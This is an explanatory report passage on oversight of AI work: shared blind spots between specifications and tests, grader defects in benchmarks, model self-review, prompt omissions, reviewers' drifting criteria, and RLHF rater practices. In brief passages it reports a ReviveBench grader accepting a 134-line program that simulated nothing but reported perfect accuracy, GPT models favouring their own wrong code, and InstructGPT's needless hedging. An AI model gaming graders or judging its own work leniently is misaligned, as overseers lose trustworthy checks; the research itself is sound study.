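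The counts exaggerate the effect, because eight of the nine extra faults in the holding pattern were variations on one symptom. All the measurements come from one system by one author. But the effect appeared in both directions, and the cancellation follows from the arithmetic regardless of who wrote the code.

The clinic could make the same mistake by checking the length of the list against a total from the same query. If the agent used 60 days instead of the requested 90, the error would change both numbers equally and they would still match. The analyst, who would otherwise recognise the slip at once, could see the match and stop looking.

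Taking expected answers from a specification solves this problem only if the specification is right. If the published holding speeds had been wrong, Canedo's repaired test would have enforced the wrong speeds. Similarly, a test that took its answers from the words "no appointment in 90 days" would catch the 60-day slip but could still miss the cancelled bookings.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found related faults in the grading programs for their benchmark, ReviveBench, in which agents repair old software or build new software from a specification. They logged 28 defects in the grading programs and other test materials. Of these, 24 caused the graders to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work. In one of those two, the grader for a fluid-flow task took a measure of accuracy from the agent's report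 instead of calculating it, so a 134-line program that simulated nothing could report a perfect value and receive full marks.

Sometimes a reference program had generated the expected answers, so running it through the grader showed only that the program reproduced its own answers. In other cases, the reference answers and grading formulas shared assumptions, so this check could not show whether someone following the specification could pass. When Liu and colleagues solved each case by the method they had told agents to use, they found four accuracy limits that the method could not meet.

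### Who found the errors

A mathematical proof that two descriptions of a task agree can miss an error that both contain. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to turn programming problems into formal specifications in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Each specification describes a correct output in two ways, as a logical statement and as a check that the computer can run. *AUXSPEC* then tries to prove that the two accept the same outputs for every valid input. Because the models derive the runnable check from the logical statement, both can contain the same misunderstanding of the problem, and the proof will still succeed.

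One of the researchers compared 300 of these specifications with the original problem descriptions, without help from a model. The specifications had already passed test cases and automatic review by other models. Between them, the human review and the attempts at proof found 14 specification errors:

- The reviewer alone found nine, all in specifications whose two versions the researchers had already proved equivalent.
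- Both methods found three.
- Only the attempts at proof found the other two, after the reviewer had missed them. In one, the condition read correctly, but Lean grouped its parts differently and rejected every output.

The reviewer could find the nine errors because the problem descriptions provided a separate account of what each program should do. But the reviewer had not written the specifications, so the result does not show how well authors find their own errors. It also does not show how many shared misunderstandings remain, because the proofs could not expose them and nobody else reviewed all 300.

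Two experts also reviewed 100 specifications that had passed the automatic checks and found ten errors. Each error was a missing restriction on what counted as a valid input. Wang and colleagues suggest that their acceptance criteria gave too little guidance on these restrictions. If so, a gap in the researchers' instructions affected both the specifications and the checks.

Canedo, who was responsible for the simulator, found errors in it. When two aircraft are about to collide, the system should tell one to climb and the other to descend. No existing test checked this, so Canedo wrote one, and it failed. If both aircraft were on final approach, the simulator told both to climb. Its log had shown opposite instructions in all 147 recorded cases because it stored the original decision and not the later change that overrode it.

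Canedo then had to consult published guidance to write a test of which aircraft should climb, and found a second error. When the choice was otherwise tied, the simulator sent the lower aircraft up through the higher one. Canedo had earlier tried to check each test by introducing a fault by hand, but that had not exposed the problem with the holding-pattern test. Canedo's explanation is that the same person wrote the test and chose the fault, so the same blind spots affected both.

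In this case the reviewer stayed the same, but the expected answers came from a different source. The clinic analyst could do something similar by picking a few patients from the clinicians' notes and using the notes to work out which of them should be on the list before looking at the query's output. That would have a fair chance of turning up a cancelled booking, even if the analyst wasn't looking for one.

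In ReviveBench, AI models helped to expose defects in the researchers' own materials. Liu and colleagues had at first blamed the model for all but one of the 28 defects. In one case, their reference program did not match a worked example in their specification on when an output should appear. They discovered this only when three models produced identical results, one step earlier than the reference. But agreement between models does not prove that they are right. In another case, four models gave the same answer, which differed from the reference, and the reference was correct. The grading program had used a different method to calculate an area.

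Cuadron and Gupta tested how much a little outside information helps an agent. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. With two of the models, they repeated the message for up to eight rounds, but more than 40% of the failures remained. Telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Similarly, an analyst might spend hours on a patient list they know is wrong, but find the fault quickly once told that a particular patient is missing.

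### What carries over to people

BOBA-Bench also includes an experiment that looks like a test of the same-person effect in AI models. Each of the ten models reviewed finished programs without being told which model had written them. Half the programs were wrong, and each wrong program had a correct counterpart by the same model. On average, reviewers were right 53% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

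The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong programs. They also rejected fewer correct programs when the programs were their own (14% to 34%, compared with 45% to 61% for other models' programs). So they seem to have been more lenient towards code like their own, rather than less able to tell whether it was correct (author blindness). Three other models showed a smaller difference on wrong programs, and four showed no clear difference. The comparison also covers different programs with different faults, so it does not isolate the effect of a model reviewing its own work.

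A person who writes both the request and the test resembles a model that writes both the code and the test, but their blind spots have different causes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) attributes shared errors among models to overlapping training data, a common base model, and shared tools and prompts. A model in a fresh session does not remember writing the code, and in this experiment it did not know whose code it was reviewing. A person usually knows when the work is their own and may be reluctant to find fault with it. The person may also have learned something since making the request, whereas a fresh session has only what it can read.

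The failure rates for AI models are therefore a poor guide to those for people. But the problem with the expected answer also applies to people, because it depends only on where the answer came from. If the analyst believes that every booking is a visit, a test based on that belief cannot correct it, whether a person or a model writes it.

None of these studies measures how often this happens to people. Canedo and the ReviveBench researchers come closest, since they were responsible for the checks as well as the work or specification being checked. But they also used AI models to help write their code, and neither study compared them with outside reviewers on the same errors. Human authors may face a harder problem than the models did. In these studies, someone could compare the work with hidden tests, problem descriptions or published procedures, but the analyst's request is often the only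 written account of what the clinic wants.

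## Do people who instruct AI systems judge the results better or worse than outsiders?

People who instruct an AI system usually know more about what they want than they write down, which should help them review the result. The best evidence that this knowledge helps comes from search engines, where people who judged results for their own past queries picked the better of two sets slightly more often than strangers did. No published experiment seems to have had both the person who wrote a prompt and an outsider review the same AI output. But other studies show what prompts tend to omit, how people's standards change when they see a result, and how much outsiders misjudge what a writer meant.

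### What prompts leave out

The escape formula assumes that the AI system follows the specification exactly. When the specification omits something, the system must guess. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt omits. The researchers compiled 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated only ten of its task's 20 requirements. The researchers then used programs and AI graders to check which requirements the outputs met.

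The three models tested (all now old) met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. That figure was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. The clinic's unwritten rule about cancelled bookings is also conditional, applying only to patients who have cancelled.

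When a model correctly guesses a requirement that the prompt leaves out, the prompt's author may not notice the omission until the model changes. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that performance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. An author who had approved the earlier version's output would have had no reason to add the missing instruction, and might not check again after the update.

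Writing down every requirement only partly solves the problem, because models followed stated requirements less reliably as prompts grew longer, with performance falling by up to 19%. Developers also seem to have trouble telling which requirements they need to state, since models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real prompts even when the test prompt left them out. However, developers may have written those requirements for earlier models that needed them.

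Yang and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves, so their results can't show whether people notice omissions in their own prompts. Onagh and Nayebi came closer to testing this, because their participants wrote at least five tests for the code they had requested and confirmed that the code passed them before submitting it. Among participants who didn't have to write a specification, the code still failed about two-thirds of the hidden tests. A simple template for the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints reduced the average number of failures only from 21.5 to 19.7, a much smaller improvement than the fuller specification described earlier produced.

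The participants' tests evidently missed many of the rules that their requests left out. We would expect this if they overlooked the same rules when writing both, but participants could also use ChatGPT to write the tests, so some of the gaps may have come from the model.

Onagh and Nayebi later gave participants a new requirement and asked them to revise their code. Those without a written specification again overestimated their score by about 23 percentage points, so returning to the work without feedback had not made them more realistic. But participants forecast only their overall score, so it is unclear which omissions they had noticed.

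Records of everyday use have a similar limitation. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed about 36,000 turns in conversations between 372 Google developers and a coding assistant. Developers used the rating buttons on only 0.6% of turns, but an AI classifier judged about 7% of turns to express dissatisfaction with the previous answer. People who instruct an AI clearly do notice and object to some bad results, but these figures would miss anyone who was happy with a wrong answer.

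### Seeing the output changes what people ask for

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often revise their idea of a good result once they see some outputs, which suggests that seeing the output may help people notice what their instructions left out. They watched nine professionals who work with language models use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's grading criteria into automatic checks. The task being evaluated was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants chose their criteria, often from a list the tool suggested, and marked outputs as good or bad.

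Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't anticipated. One who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found rules that weren't in the prompt. Another was unsure whether a name taken from a hashtag should count, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Shankar and colleagues called this change in standards "criteria drift" and concluded that people can't fully settle their criteria before judging outputs.

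The clinic analyst could learn from the patient list in the same way. Suppose the list includes a patient recorded as having moved to another clinic. The analyst didn't think about such patients when writing the request, but would immediately see that nobody should call them. An outsider might spot the entry too, but would probably have to ask whether the clinic still wanted to call.

The same five participants also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the outputs. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing many outputs fall short, they decided it was enough if most entities were proper nouns. An analyst who wanted a phone number for every patient might likewise settle for most of them after seeing the gaps. That could be a sensible correction of an unrealistic demand or a way of accepting poor work.

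Criteria drift is good evidence that people's standards can change after they write a request. It is weaker evidence about people who write their own prompts, because Shankar and colleagues supplied the prompt and only three participants changed it.

### Discovering omissions or lowering standards?

Criteria drift can make a review better or worse. An author who discovers an omission in the output becomes more likely to catch the fault, while one who adjusts their standards to match the output becomes less likely to catch it.

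Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found signs of both better and worse judgement. Their participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers, and ten people who had received help with nutrition or maths. Each wrote criteria for AI answers to three prompts in their field, once after reading only the prompt and again after reading three answers.

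Both the professionals and the others added criteria when an answer was wrong or incomplete. One dietitian added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. But they also added criteria that described what an answer already did. When one answer began by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added that answers should say this right away. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 4.2.

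Some of their earlier concerns seemed to fade. The dietitians' average number of criteria about asking follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. But the later count included only criteria that people added or revised, so the dietitians may have been satisfied with what they had already written. Extra time to think may also explain some of the new criteria, since there was no comparison group that spent the second period without seeing answers.

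None of these participants had written the prompts, but their standards still moved towards the outputs. If outsiders' standards move as much as those of people who wrote the prompts, this kind of drift makes both groups worse at reviewing without creating a difference between them.

Some apparent drift may be plain inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds. One human-written idea appeared in both, typically about three weeks apart, and the researchers weren't told it would. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily have been chance. Individual ratings were much less stable. Agreement between rounds was 0.59 on a correlation-like measure where 1 would mean identical ratings, and one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before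 the change was clearly more than noise.

The researchers continued to give about the same importance to qualities such as originality and clarity. So an author who rejects an output today and accepts it next month may still want the same things. But inconsistency can't fully explain the EvalGen results, because those participants described the new criteria they wanted and gave reasons for them.

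Expectations may also affect how people judge a system they have instructed. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six models to create an image, write a message and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person read a description of the model that was accurate, too flattering or not flattering enough. People's opinions of the model changed as they used it, but the change had no clear relationship to the quality of their finished work, as graded by GPT-5. It was much more closely related to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it.

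On the acronym task, people who overestimated the model submitted work about twice as close to its wording as people who underestimated it. They may have looked at its suggestions less critically, though their finished work was no worse. They were giving an opinion of the model rather than deciding whether to accept a particular output, so the results don't show that expectations cause people to miss faults. No outsiders rated the same work, and outsiders who had read the same descriptions might have been just as biased.

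An experiment could separate discovering omissions from lowering standards by randomly showing different outputs to analysts who wrote the same request. Some would see a list with every phone number, and others would see one with many missing. If the second group were more willing to accept gaps in later lists, the output would have changed their standard. A clinic manager who had seen neither list could then say whether incomplete lists were acceptable.

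An output can prompt new criteria only if the reviewer notices a problem in it, so the analyst's list would not reveal the mistake about cancelled bookings. Dietitians noticed missing advice because they already knew what a good answer should contain.

### What outsiders don't know

An outside reviewer lacks much of what the author knows. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, measured how well outsiders can identify an author's emotions. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts with 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

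Agreement with the writers was weak. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Averaged across emotions, strangers from a similar background identified 29% of the cases that the writers had labelled, and those from a different background identified 24%. AI models identified 50%, but they also chose many wrong labels.

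These figures probably overstate how much worse an outsider would do at reviewing a patient list. People's feelings are more private than the purpose of a phone call, and someone choosing among 27 emotions can easily pick a similar one. Li and colleagues also treated the labels people gave their own posts as correct by definition, but people may have labelled inconsistently, especially as some posts were up to a year old.

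Research on search engines offers a closer comparison, because a query resembles a task specification and the search results resemble an output. To test a search engine, researchers ask people to judge whether each result is relevant to a query, and these judges often had no part in writing the query. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) notes that newer test collections often give judges no description of what the searcher wanted, so they have to interpret the query themselves.

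*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of judge: experts who had created the search topics, experts who had not, and people who were neither experts nor creators. Agreement between the groups was low. Reviewing this work in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) report that topic creators agreed more with the other experts than with the non-experts. Some of the topic creators' advantage therefore probably comes from knowing the subject, and another reviewer could have the same knowledge.

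An author can also pass on some knowledge in writing. *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues) describes a 2008 study by Kinney and colleagues in which non-experts judged results better after experts gave them a statement of what the searcher wanted. Such a statement could also pass on the author's false beliefs, as could the opening meeting in Fagan's inspections.

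Voorhees found in 2000 that using other people's judgements instead of the topic authors' had little effect on which search systems scored best. This doesn't show that authors and outsiders are interchangeable when reviewing a single piece of work. Disagreements can cancel out when judgements are averaged over many topics to compare search systems, but not when one person decides whether to approve one patient list.

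### Searchers against strangers

Chouldechova and Mease came closest to directly testing authors against outsiders. Paid judges submitted 23,530 queries from their own Google histories. Judges then saw a query with two sets of ten results side by side and chose the set they would prefer if they had made the search. Each query went to its owner and five other judges. Because the same people were owners of some queries and outsiders for others, differences in skill should largely even out. The researchers didn't tell judges which queries were theirs, although many would have recognised them.

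In five experiments, the researchers made one set worse by changing Google's ranking. A judgement scored +1 for choosing the better set, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse one. Owners had a higher average score in all five, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. The table gives the number of judgements needed to show that the better set really was better.

| How the worse set differed | Owners needed | Outsiders needed | Significant difference between owners and outsiders? | Was the better set Google's usual top ten? |
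|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results 42–50 replaced results 12–20 | 19 | 24 | Yes | No |
| Two high results swapped with two lower ones | 191 | 322 | Yes | Yes |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | No | Yes |
| Result 21 moved up to fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | No | No |
| Google searched without the query's third word | 24 | 43 | Yes | Yes |

The savings were as high as 44%, but the difference in accuracy was small. Owners' average score was 0.003 to 0.049 higher. Even the largest gap would correspond to only about two to five judgements in every 100 improving.

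Memory could also explain part of the owners' advantage. When the better set was Google's usual top ten, owners may have preferred it because they had seen it before. Chouldechova and Mease designed the first experiment to avoid this problem, and owners still did significantly better. The only other experiment that avoided it showed no significant difference, but its two sets were so alike that even owners could barely tell them apart.

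The experiment with the missing word is the most relevant to AI oversight. In one example, Google received "Chase Freedom double warranty" instead of the full query, "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty". Outsiders could see the full query, so they had enough information to notice that the results didn't match it. They still chose the worse set more often than owners did, perhaps because owners knew which words mattered most.

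Chouldechova and Mease ran a sixth experiment, on a change that Google was considering. Outsiders disliked the change, while owners were roughly neutral, which was closer to how ordinary users had responded. The researchers published no details of the change, so others can't check whether the owners were right.

These experiments support the view that authors have an advantage when a system misses what they wanted. But the faults, like the errors planted in essays and requirements documents, did not come from the authors' own mistakes. If someone had confused two drug names and searched for the wrong one, the researchers would still have counted the usual results for that name as the better set.

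### Authors also misjudge their own topics

People who know what they want may still check results carelessly. The seven members of Sakai's team wrote 50 search topics and judged an average of 207 web pages for each. Two outsiders also judged every page. For half of the topics, the researchers found 218 serious disagreements, in which the topic's author had called a page irrelevant but both outsiders had called it relevant, and at least one had called it highly relevant.

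When the authors looked at these pages again, they changed their minds about 102 of them (47%). Many of their notes on the pages they now considered highly relevant amounted to admitting that they didn't know how they had missed them. The topics were often simple, such as the price of a PlayStation 5, so the authors almost certainly understood what they were looking for. Most of these errors look like lapses of attention during a long task, which a second reader can catch without knowing more than the author.

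The 47% covers only pages that two outsiders had already disputed, so it is not an error rate for authors' judgements in general. The authors knew about the disputes when they rechecked the pages. They also had fewer than ten pages per topic to recheck, and may have paid more attention. The rate varied widely between authors. One reversed 2 of 15 judgements and another reversed 27 of 34.

The authors stood by their original judgement on the other 116 pages, so by their standard both outsiders were wrong about those pages. A reviewer who accepted a page because two other people agreed on it would have been wrong slightly more often than right. The clinic could sensibly treat an outsider's objection as a reason for the analyst to look again, without assuming that the outsider is correct.

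The choice of outsider also mattered. Sakai and colleagues used judges from two sites and compared how each group's judgements ranked the search systems with how the topic writers' judgements ranked them. When the systems were ranked by a standard measure of search quality, agreement with the topic writers' ranking was 0.74 for one group and 0.49 for the other, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers concluded that the outsiders' training and motivation may matter more than whether the judge wrote the topic.

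### Which reviewer has the advantage?

The table below combines these results with the earlier evidence from proofreading and communication. It assumes the author and the outsider are equally skilled and careful. "Moderate" means that at least one experiment compared authors with outsiders on a similar kind of fault, though not in AI output that the authors had requested.

| Fault | Clinic example | Who has the advantage | Strength of evidence |
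|---|---|---|---|
| The author holds a false belief | The analyst thinks every booking is a visit | An outsider who doesn't share the belief and has a way to check it | Weak. The argument is plausible, but no study described here compares authors and outsiders on these faults |
| The author knows something but didn't write it down | The calls are about repeat prescriptions | The author, if they remember it during review | Moderate. Chouldechova and Mease found a small advantage for people judging their own searches |
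| The system misreads an ambiguous request | The list covers the next 90 days instead of the past 90 | The author, if the output makes the misreading visible | Weak. Li and colleagues found that outsiders often misread what authors meant, but did not test faults in outputs |
| The author hadn't considered something that the output reveals | The list includes a patient who has moved away | Probably the author, who can decide what the clinic wants | Weak. Shankar and colleagues and Szymanski and colleagues saw people add criteria, but did not compare authors with outsiders |
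| The output contradicts a clear and correct request | The agent uses 60 days instead of 90 | Neither, by much | Moderate. The larger proofreading experiments found little difference, but used errors planted in essays |
| The author overlooks something during a long review | The analyst skips a wrong entry among several hundred | A careful second reader | Moderate. Sakai and colleagues reversed nearly half of their disputed judgements, but knew that outsiders had disagreed |

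## How far do instruction writers and raters overlap in RLHF?

In RLHF, developers write the rating instructions and usually have other people rate the answers, but the two groups don't work independently. Developers train the raters and often keep the ones who agree with them. A mistake in the developers' idea of a good answer can therefore affect every rating, even if no developer rates anything.

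RLHF has two kinds of specification. A prompt describes what one user wants from the model, and the rating instructions describe what makes an answer good in general. Raters sometimes write the prompts, in which case they know what the prompts were for, but they rarely help write the rating instructions.

### How OpenAI divided the work

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers, and usually only one contractor judged each comparison. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They chose contractors partly for agreement with their own judgements, and acknowledged that they were aligning the model to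 their own preferences.

As outsiders, the contractors also couldn't see what a customer planned to do with an answer, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors might misread what the customer meant. The contractors therefore knew less than the prompt's author, but still depended on the researchers for their idea of a good answer.

InstructGPT's unnecessary hedging may have come directly from the instructions given to contractors. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, although the researchers noted that the pumpkin would probably explode. They had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this led contractors to favour hedging and the reward model to learn that preference. They did not test this by changing the instruction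 and retraining.

If the instruction writers were right about the cause, the contractors passed the fault on by following the instruction, and the writers noticed it when they saw the finished model. That counts against the strong claim that people can't see faults in their own specifications. But refusing to predict what would happen to a pumpkin is an obvious mistake, and the example doesn't show how many less obvious ones the writers missed.

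The researchers also changed the instructions between training and evaluation. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final evaluations they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers described as "what we really care about". Under the training instructions, contractors could have rewarded a helpful but false answer again during evaluation, so the change made the review less dependent on the specification used in training.

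### Raters who wrote the prompts

In some projects, people rated answers to their own prompts. Anthropic did this for the data described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai and colleagues, and Meta did it for *Llama 2* (2023). An academic example is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like answers that draw on stored information about them. NVIDIA kept prompt writing separate from rating in the dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues.

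| Project | Who wrote the prompts | Who set the rating criteria | Who rated | How the developers checked or chose raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Mostly OpenAI's customers | OpenAI's researchers | Contractors | Screening, partly for agreement with the researchers |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data, 2022 | The raters | Anthropic's researchers, who left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the raters | Crowdworkers | Spot checks of the raters' writing |
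| Llama 2, 2023 | The raters | Meta | Hired annotators | Screening for agreement with Meta's criteria |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Users of ChatGPT | NVIDIA's researchers | Annotators from two outside companies | Qualifications, quality control and removal of outlying ratings |
| Memory-aware reward model, 2026 | The raters | The researchers, who asked which answer people would prefer to receive | Online participants | Attention checks |

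Anthropic's workers knew what they wanted from each conversation, yet they agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of choices between two answers. Random guessing would give about 50%. The workers may have been careless, or they may have known something about their own requests that the researchers didn't. The researchers could have asked the workers to explain the disputed choices to find out which.

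Even when workers knew the purpose of a prompt, they often preferred answers containing broken web links, although Bai and colleagues had told them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. Clicking a link would have shown that it didn't work. The researchers hadn't expected workers to do much fact-checking, so the review failed because nobody checked the links, regardless of who had written the prompt.

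Anthropic chose workers by the quality of their conversations, conjecturing that people who write well also judge answers well. If that is true, people who write poor prompts also tend to be poor reviewers. Specification and review would then fail together more often across the whole group, even when no false belief causes both failures. Having someone else review a weak author's outputs would help, but mainly because the new reviewer would be better on average.

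The memory study comes closest of these projects to comparing prompt authors with outsiders, although its outsiders were AI models. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and an AI judge saw the same questions, answers and stored information. The judge matched 59.6% of the participants' strong preferences, about as well as always guessing the more common choice. It also favoured answers that used the stored information more often than participants did. An outsider can misjudge what a person wants even with notes about them, but the study had no human outsiders, so it can't establish how much of the gap came from using an AI judge.

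Prompt authors don't always agree with themselves either. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and chose the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where their first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. If each choice has an 80% chance of matching what the person would prefer on reflection, two choices would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. This is a rough estimate from very few people, but it suggests that one rating in five may be noise.

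Outsiders can't fill in most of a table like the one above for the leading commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the published documents of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. It found that developers generally chose the objectives themselves, and that recent releases gave few details of how developers selected prompts or who rated the answers.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which discloses more than most papers, reports that Meta kept a process similar to Llama 2's, let annotators edit the answer they had chosen, and gave them regular feedback on their work. Such feedback can correct careless ratings but can also teach annotators to repeat the developer's mistakes.

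### Evidence that instructions shape ratings

Before RLHF became common, Parmar and colleagues (*Don't Blame the Annotator*, 2022) argued that many biases in language-understanding benchmarks start in the instructions that dataset creators write, rather than with the crowdworkers. Those workers wrote examples, so they had more opportunity to copy a pattern from the instructions than a rater who chooses between two answers.

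A more direct test changes the instructions but keeps the same rater. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had GPT-5.4 classify 392 conversations under six definitions of each kind of harmful content. The definitions of hate speech produced nearly the same labels, but for non-violent crime, two sets of labels could disagree on between 20.9% and 58.7% of conversations. A short definition of non-violent crime doesn't settle whether it covers copyright infringement or drug manufacturing, so the labels depended heavily on who had written the definition.

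The format of the question also affects how often raters agree. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of comparisons when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53%. Splitting the question seems to have removed some confusion about how to trade one quality against the other, but it can't have shown whether the developers' idea of safety was right.

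Companies that hire raters may add their own instructions. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators managed by Scale AI tended to give firm preferences, while those managed by another company, Translated, more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to do this, perhaps unintentionally. But Translated's annotators also worked on different prompts, which may have been easier, so the answers may have differed less. If training was the cause, NVIDIA's published guidelines left out part of the specification that annotators followed.

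### Why more raters don't remove a shared error

Suppose again that the rating instructions mistakenly favour a confident tone. Each rater scores how many points better a confident answer is than a cautious one. Rater i's score is

xᵢ = d + b + eᵢ

Here d is the true difference in quality, b is the bias that everyone takes from the instructions, and eᵢ is that rater's individual error. Individual errors average zero, are independent of one another, and have a standard deviation of σ. If n raters score the same pair, the root-mean-square error of their average is

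√(b² + σ²/n)

Adding raters reduces the error from individual noise but not from the bias they share. With a shared bias of 0.5 points and individual noise of 1 point, the root-mean-square error falls from about 1.12 points with one rater to 0.54 with 25, and it never falls below 0.5 however many raters are added.

More raters can even make the wrong result more likely. Suppose the cautious answer is really 0.3 points better, but the bias makes the confident answer appear 0.2 points better. A single rater is noisy enough to choose the cautious answer quite often by chance, but a large group hardly ever does. The last column of the table assumes that individual errors follow a normal distribution.

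| Raters | Root-mean-square error | Chance that the worse answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 25 | 0.54 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.51 | 98% |

Even a bias b as large as 0.5 would cancel out when raters compared two answers if it were added equally to both. The bias does damage only when the instructions favour some answers over others, for example by telling raters to reward hedging.

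The problem remains even with only one rater per comparison, as InstructGPT usually had. A reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons, so individual errors can largely average out across prompts, but a preference for hedging that recurs across comparisons does not. The reward model can't distinguish it from a real human preference.

The bias acts as one of Salako and Strigini's common influences, because the developers' beliefs when they wrote the instructions affect every rating. To reduce it, the developers would need ratings from people whose idea of a good answer doesn't come from those instructions, such as the users who wrote the prompts.

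### When high agreement misleads

Agreement between raters measures σ and gives almost no information about b. In the example, two raters would choose the same answer only 51% of the time. If training cut individual noise from 1 point to 0.1, they would agree 96% of the time, but each would choose the worse answer 98% of the time.

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that when people sorting text into categories consistently reach similar results, we can infer that they understand the guidelines in a similar way. This reliability is necessary to show that the categories capture the truth, but it isn't sufficient.

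A related rule, associated with the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, is that people who write a coding scheme should not supply the data for its reliability test. They may agree because of what they discussed while writing the scheme, so their agreement is weak evidence that the written instructions are clear. New coders who have only the instructions provide a fairer test.

RLHF developers don't usually rate the whole dataset themselves, so instruction writers and raters are at least partly separate. But choosing raters who agree with the developers makes the two groups less independent. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), for example, gave candidates a qualification test and kept the 16 annotators who agreed most with the researchers. A chat room shared by raters and researchers has a similar effect, because a rater who asks the researchers about an edge case is no longer relying on the written instructions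 alone. Both practices can make ratings more faithful to what the developers want, but they don't test whether the developers want the right thing.

Screening may not explain why raters agree. OpenAI's training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test did so 77.3% of the time. The two groups came from the same suppliers, and a shared background could also have helped them agree.

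Discarding outlying ratings raises agreement almost automatically. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five annotators rated each pair of answers, and Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest together. They also dropped pairs on which those three differed widely. Agreement among the remaining ratings was 0.89 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily.

If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would make the same choice, so keeping only the three most similar ratings would always give perfect agreement. The effect would be weaker in NVIDIA's data, because the scale had six levels of preference and many pairs probably had fewer than five ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement figure partly to the filtering and partly to careful recruitment and quality control.

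For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports agreement on helpfulness of 0.465 at first, 0.706 after better quality control, and 0.791 after further processing. By the end, about half of all annotations had been excluded. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the ratings with the discarded ones included and found an agreement of 0.389. Part of the drop may come from measuring the difference between two scores, which is usually noisier than a single score.

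The discarded disagreements can contain evidence of specification faults. Zhang and colleagues found that unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements they sampled from two datasets. In one case, a user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other displayed a server's command prompt and waited. Both are reasonable readings of the request. A developer who removes the pair as noise loses evidence that the request was ambiguous.

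More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved these ambiguities or matters of taste, such as the preferred length of an answer. Plain errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other, so some ratings deserved removal.

Checking each rater against their own earlier answers doesn't solve the problem either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give ratings without having a settled preference. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Choosing which raters to exclude can therefore change what the model learns, much as changing the instructions would.

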